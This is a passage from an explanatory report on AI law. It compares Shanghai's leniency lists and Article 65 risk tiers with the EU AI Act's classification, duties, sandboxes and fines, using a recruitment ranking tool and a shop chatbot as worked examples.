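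Leniency then spread across the Yangtze River Delta, which comprises Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui. The four governments' first joint lists, in force from March 2022, covered 21 violations in meteorology and in culture and tourism, according to SHINE's *Unified list of impunity rules benefit Yangtze River Delta companies*. Their market regulators issued joint rules in 2023 and replaced them with a longer version on 1 February 2026. The region excused 18,200 cases and waived more than 500 million yuan in fines under the 2023 version, according to Miao's (2026) *China’s Yangtze River Delta Region Updates Leniency Rules to Boost Business Environment*. The average is only about 27,000 yuan per case, but the total may not have been calculated the same way as Shanghai's.

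### The commission's 2023 list

The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, the department in charge of the AI industry, issued its own no-penalty list, *上海市经济和信息化领域轻微违法行为依法不予行政处罚清单* (2023), on 30 March 2023, six months after the AI regulations took effect. The list is in effect from 5 May 2023 to 4 May 2028. Someone checking whether Shanghai has carried out Article 65 could easily take it for the list described in that article's third paragraph.

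None of the seven items on the no-penalty list concerns AI. Three cover radio equipment, three cover monitored chemicals, and one covers using more electricity than a contract allows. The commission based the list on the Administrative Penalty Law and a citywide policy on leniency, and the notice issuing it doesn't cite the AI regulations.

The list could still help an AI company by accident. The first item covers using a radio frequency, or setting up or using a radio station, without a required permit. Suppose a robotics firm installs an unlicensed transmitter to control robots in its yard. Officials could confiscate the equipment and fine the firm up to 50,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if it refused to stop. To escape a penalty, the firm has to meet five conditions:

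1. **It is the firm's first such violation.** An earlier unlicensed transmitter would rule it out.
2. **The firm corrects the violation promptly.** It can do so unprompted or after officials point out the problem.
3. **There was no harmful interference with lawful radio services.** If the signal disrupted a nearby airport's communications, the firm fails here, however quickly it switched off.
4. **The firm dismantles and destroys the equipment itself.** Putting the transmitter in a cupboard is not enough.
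5. **The firm made no illegal gains.** Income from a paid robot show that relied on the transmitter would probably count against it.

A firm that meets all five pays no fine but loses its transmitter, and it should still expect criticism, a talk or a letter. If it meets only four, this item doesn't protect it. Under the notes to the list, officials must also excuse unlisted minor violations that meet the conditions in national law, so the firm could still argue its case directly under Article 33.

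### Whether other lists cover AI

The market and cyberspace regulators are the most likely to write a no-penalty list for AI. The market regulator's 2024 measures come with a list of excusable violations, but it is unconfirmed whether any of them are specific to AI, or whether the city's cyberspace regulator has listed AI-related violations. The 2026 regional rules mention AI and, according to Miao, promise emerging industries an approach of "inclusiveness and prudence". That promise is general and does not specify which violations would be excused.

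A company can benefit even if the no-penalty list has no item on AI, because the existing tests depend on what happened and how serious it was. Suppose the shop's chatbot tells a customer that its tea is "the best in China", and officials treat the answer as advertising. The 2019 list excused such wording if it appeared only on the advertiser's own premises or online channels, and if the business had not been caught before, had caused no harm and had corrected the wording. A shop that fixed the chatbot the same day would have a good case for similar treatment now.

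The developer of the chatbot might find it harder to avoid a penalty. Under the 2024 measures, officials can't treat an offender's fault as small if the offender has specialist knowledge or long experience in the field. They can if the offender had a working compliance system, so an AI supplier facing the market regulator has some reason to keep good records of its tests.

An employer is unlikely to be excused once its ranking software has affected real applicants. If it had forgotten to publish a required notice about automated decisions but added it before anyone applied, it might pass the first test. If the software had already marked down hundreds of women, the employer would struggle to argue that the harm was slight. Article 33 would apply whichever department handled the case.

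### Leniency and deterrence

The case for leniency is strongest where the rules are new and the fines are large. A start-up can easily miss a filing requirement that experienced lawyers would argue about, and a penalty on its record can do more damage than the mistake did. Companies may be more willing to report their own errors if they don't expect a fine. The published lists also make officials in different districts more likely to treat the same lapse alike.

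Excusing minor violations could lead companies to assume they won't be punished for a first offence. Shanghai's market regulation rules address this risk fairly well. A company that keeps significant profits from a violation can't claim leniency on the grounds that the profits were small, and an excused violation stays on file as a previous offence. The 2024 measures rule out leniency for serious harm to health, life or property. They also call for caution in granting leniency if a company deliberately or very carelessly harmed children, elderly people or disabled people.

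It is harder to say whether the lists have made companies more or less careful. The justice bureau and Miao count cases and waived fines, which shows that officials use the lists. The share of excused companies that broke the same rule again would be much better evidence, but neither source gives it.

AI makes the worry more serious because the tests depend on officials being able to see how much harm a violation did. They usually can with a blocked hydrant or a misleading advertisement. It is much harder with a biased ranking, which can go unnoticed for a long time, and the employer may still describe it as a first violation with no complaints. A sensible AI list would excuse late paperwork and missing notices, but require evidence about the people affected before excusing anything that influenced a decision about them.

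## Classifying the same products under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also sets duties according to risk, but unlike Article 65 it contains its own criteria. A company can check, in order, whether the Act prohibits what its product does, whether the product is high-risk, and whether the company must tell people that they are dealing with AI. If none of these applies, the company has very few duties for that product.

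Most duties fall on providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work, such as an employer using ranking software it has bought. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. A Shanghai developer whose software ranks applicants for jobs in Paris would therefore have to comply.

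### The timetable after the digital omnibus

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. EU legislators changed the timetable in July 2026 through the "digital omnibus", the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Their main reason for postponing the high-risk duties was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

- **2 February 2025:** the original prohibitions took effect.
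- **2 August 2025:** rules for general-purpose AI models took effect.
- **2 August 2026:** transparency duties took effect.
- **2 December 2026:** two new prohibitions took effect.
- **2 August 2027:** every member state must have a working AI sandbox, a year later than first planned.
- **2 December 2027:** high-risk duties start for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment. The original date was 2 August 2026.
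- **2 August 2028:** high-risk duties start for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The original date was 2 August 2027.

### Prohibited practices

Article 5 does not prohibit either example product in its ordinary form, but an extra feature could make a product unlawful. Ranking software that inferred applicants' emotions from their faces or voices in video interviews would be unlawful. The Act bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's 2025 guidance on the prohibitions applies the ban to recruitment. Software that used applicants' photographs to infer their race or religion would also be unlawful.

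Suggesting a matching product would not make the chatbot a prohibited system under the Act. It would have to do something fairly extreme, such as using deceptive techniques that distort customers' decisions and cause them significant harm.

The two new prohibitions cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They could affect a clothes shop whose chatbot lets customers try on outfits virtually. An ordinary try-on tool is lawful, but its provider would break the law if users could predictably and repeatedly make it undress people in photographs and the provider had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this.

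### Why the ranking software is high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent safety assessment under the laws in Annex I. Or it can have one of the uses in Annex III, which cover eight areas, including biometrics, education, border control and the courts. The ranking software closely matches the employment entry in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

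Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. To qualify, a system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them, unless a person properly reviews the result
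- prepare for an assessment

The developer's software is unlikely to qualify for the exemption for systems that only prepare for an assessment, even though a recruiter makes the final choice. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, denies the exemption to a very similar tool because its rankings were a primary input to recruiters' decisions, although recruiters could override them. The exemption also never covers a system that profiles people, which includes using personal data to predict their performance at work, as ranking software normally does.

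Some other recruitment tools are exempt from high-risk classification. The Commission's examples include software that schedules interviews, checks an applicant's professional licence against an official register, or sorts CVs into a searchable database. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database. A tool that helps candidates improve their own CVs falls outside the recruitment entry altogether, because the employer has no control over it.

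Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of systems that are high-risk, not high-risk or exempt for each use in Annex III. These examples are persuasive but not binding. The Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft in September. Even so, the wording of Annex III leaves little doubt about how to classify the ranking software.

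### What the provider and the employer must do

From 2 December 2027, the software's provider must:

1. **Manage the risks.** It identifies possible harms, such as the software marking down women or disabled applicants, and reduces them throughout the product's life.
2. **Control the data.** It checks that the training and test data are suitable and looks for bias. The omnibus keeps a narrow exception that lets it use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, if other data can't reveal the bias. It must then delete the data once it has corrected the problem.
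3. **Build in records and human control.** The software logs its operation, comes with clear instructions, and lets a recruiter understand and override its rankings.
4. **Meet technical standards.** The software must be suitably accurate, robust and secure.
5. **Assess conformity.** The provider checks the system against these requirements before launch, signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the system.
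6. **Keep watching.** It monitors the software in use and reports serious incidents.

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider of a recruitment system carries out the conformity assessment through "internal control", without an outside assessor. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps. The provider verifies its quality management system, examines the technical documentation against the legal requirements, and checks that its development process and later monitoring match that documentation. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, though changes it planned and documented in advance don't count.

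Self-assessment is cheaper and faster than an outside review, but it relies on a company to find fault with a product it wants to sell. Authorities can inspect the documentation later and impose fines. The Commission can require outside assessors for recruitment systems if self-assessment proves inadequate. China's national ethics review also relies mostly on the developer's own committee.

The employer must also follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the software, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the software. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the software's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

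Ranking software that a provider puts on the EU market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties unless the provider significantly changes its design after that date. The omnibus clarifies that this exemption also covers further copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private employers could keep using an unchanged older product indefinitely. Developers therefore have some reason to launch early and avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make the rankings fairer.

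### Why the chatbot mainly owes disclosure

The chatbot answers questions about deliveries and refunds, which is not an Annex III use, and it is not a safety component. The main duty that applies to it comes from Article 50(1), quoted in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

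According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the notice must be clear, accessible and present from the start of the first interaction. The Commission also interprets the "obvious" exception narrowly. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* advises companies to assume that help-desk assistants won't qualify for it. A short opening line such as "You are chatting with an AI assistant" would be sensible. A menu of fixed replies probably needs no notice, because the duty covers systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange.

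The duty falls on the provider, which is the supplier if the shop rents a finished chatbot under the supplier's brand. If the shop commissions its own chatbot and puts its own name on it, the shop is probably the provider and has to make sure the notice is there.

Article 50(2) also requires providers of AI that generates text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. This could cover a chatbot that writes its own answers. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

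The chatbot's classification would depend on the purpose its provider specifies. It would be high-risk if it assessed customers' creditworthiness before offering them payment by instalments, or recognised their emotions from their voices. A pharmacy chatbot intended to calculate drug doses could be a medical device and become high-risk through Annex I. Under the EU rules, the same underlying software can therefore be high-risk in one product and not in another, whereas Shanghai's Article 65 leaves open whether one product can belong to two tiers. An employer that repurposed a general chatbot to rank applicants could itself become the provider of a high-risk system.

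### Everything else, and general-purpose models

Most AI systems, such as a program that predicts how much stock a shop will need, are neither high-risk nor subject to transparency duties. Their providers can follow voluntary codes of conduct, and other laws still apply. Article 4 also requires all providers and deployers to support AI literacy, which means helping staff learn enough to use AI sensibly. The omnibus softened this duty, so companies no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of knowledge. For a small shop, a short training session on its chatbot's common mistakes would probably be enough.

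Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. A shop or software developer that builds on someone else's model does not normally take on these duties.

### Sandboxes with a legal guarantee

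Under Article 57, each member state must ensure that its authorities set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. The Commission's AI Office may add one at EU level for the systems it supervises. A company entering a sandbox and the authority agree on a plan that sets the aims, conditions, methods and duration of the trial. Officials supervise the work and advise on how to comply. At the end, the company can obtain written proof of what it did and a report on the results. Other authorities must take these documents into account when they assess the product. Access is generally free for small companies.

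The ranking software's developer could use a sandbox to test for bias before launch. If it keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no administrative fines for breaching the AI Act. According to the text of Article 57(12) reproduced by activeMind.legal, the protection extends to other laws only if the authorities responsible for them took an active part in supervising the trial and gave guidance on compliance. A developer worried about data protection fines would therefore want the data protection authority involved from the start.

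An applicant who suffers damage during the trial can still claim compensation from the developer. Authorities can also suspend the trial, temporarily or permanently, if the developer can't adequately reduce a serious risk (WilmerHale, *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act*, 2024).

It is too early to say how useful the sandboxes will be. The European Parliament Think Tank's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank warning, based on financial technology, that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. The Act guarantees sandboxes, but a small or slow one could still turn most applicants away.

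### Fines and small companies

Article 99 sets three maximum fines, summarised in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices
- €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including of the high-risk and transparency duties
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information

Fines for large companies are capped at the higher of the two amounts. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower amount, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million that sells a chatbot without the required notice can be fined at most €300,000.

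The omnibus gave "small mid-caps" (companies that have just outgrown the small-business category) the same relief for everything except prohibited practices. A mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would pay at most €3 million for the missing notice, but up to €35 million for a prohibited practice.

Providers of general-purpose models face separate fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*.

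The Act has no equivalent of Shanghai's no-penalty lists, and it has less need of one because authorities can already respond mildly to minor breaches. Article 99 sets only maximum fines, unlike the Chinese laws with high minimums, and it allows member states to provide for warnings.

### How similar the two systems are

Shanghai's tiers are similar to the EU's at a general level, as commentators often note, but the details differ much more. Both systems set duties according to risk, use lists to identify high-risk AI and provide for some disclosure below that level.

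| | Shanghai, Article 65 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tiers | Three, but medium and low risk carry the same duties | Usually described as four: prohibited, high-risk, transparency duties and everything else |
| Where the criteria are written | Left to the city government, with none published so far | In the Act and its annexes |
| Who reviews high-risk products | Not specified | The provider for recruitment and most other Annex III uses; outside assessors for some biometric systems and many Annex I products |
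| Duties below high risk | Prior disclosure and after-the-fact control, with no details | Notices and content marking for some systems; AI literacy measures for all |
| Sandbox | Officials must explore one | Every member state must have one by 2 August 2027 |
| Penalties and leniency | No fines of its own; optional list of minor violations that go unpunished | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover; lower limits for smaller companies; no fines under the Act for good-faith sandbox participants |
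| Legal rank | Local regulation, below national law | EU regulation, directly binding in every member state |

The EU's four tiers can also overlap, though they are usually described as separate. A chatbot that interviewed and scored job applicants, for example, would be high-risk and have transparency duties.

The biggest difference is that the EU wrote its list and the resulting duties into binding law, while Article 65 left them to later rules. Annex III lists uses of AI, so a developer can classify its ranking software while still designing it, whereas a company in Shanghai might have to wait for officials to name its product.

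The list is written into the law as Annex III, but the Commission can amend it without a new Act, provided that neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects. Shanghai's legislature could have done something similar by adopting a short initial list and letting the city government update it.

The EU's approach has its own problems, because legislators set detailed duties and deadlines before the supporting standards existed and had to reopen the law two years later. As a result, neither system currently imposes its high-risk duties on the ranking software in practice. But a developer selling in the EU can start preparing because it knows what it will have to do and when, while a developer in Shanghai can only guess at both.

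This gap is partly due to the laws' different purposes. The AI Act regulates a market of 27 countries and has to prevent them from setting conflicting rules. The Shanghai regulations promote one city's industry and rank below national law, so it would be unfair to expect a single article in them to match the AI Act. But these differences don't explain the missing list, because the city has the power to write one.

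China's national rules are a better match for the AI Act in legal weight but differ in form. Matt O'Shaughnessy and Matt Sheehan's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023) describes the EU's approach as mainly horizontal, with one law covering many uses of AI, and China's as mainly vertical, with separate rules for particular technologies. Article 65 covers AI products and services in general, so in this respect it is closer to the EU's approach than to China's national one.

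In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that the Chinese government has been strategically lenient towards AI companies, which may help them compete in the short term but could leave regulators unprepared for serious accidents. This leniency might explain why Shanghai's tiers are unfinished, but slow administration could also explain it.
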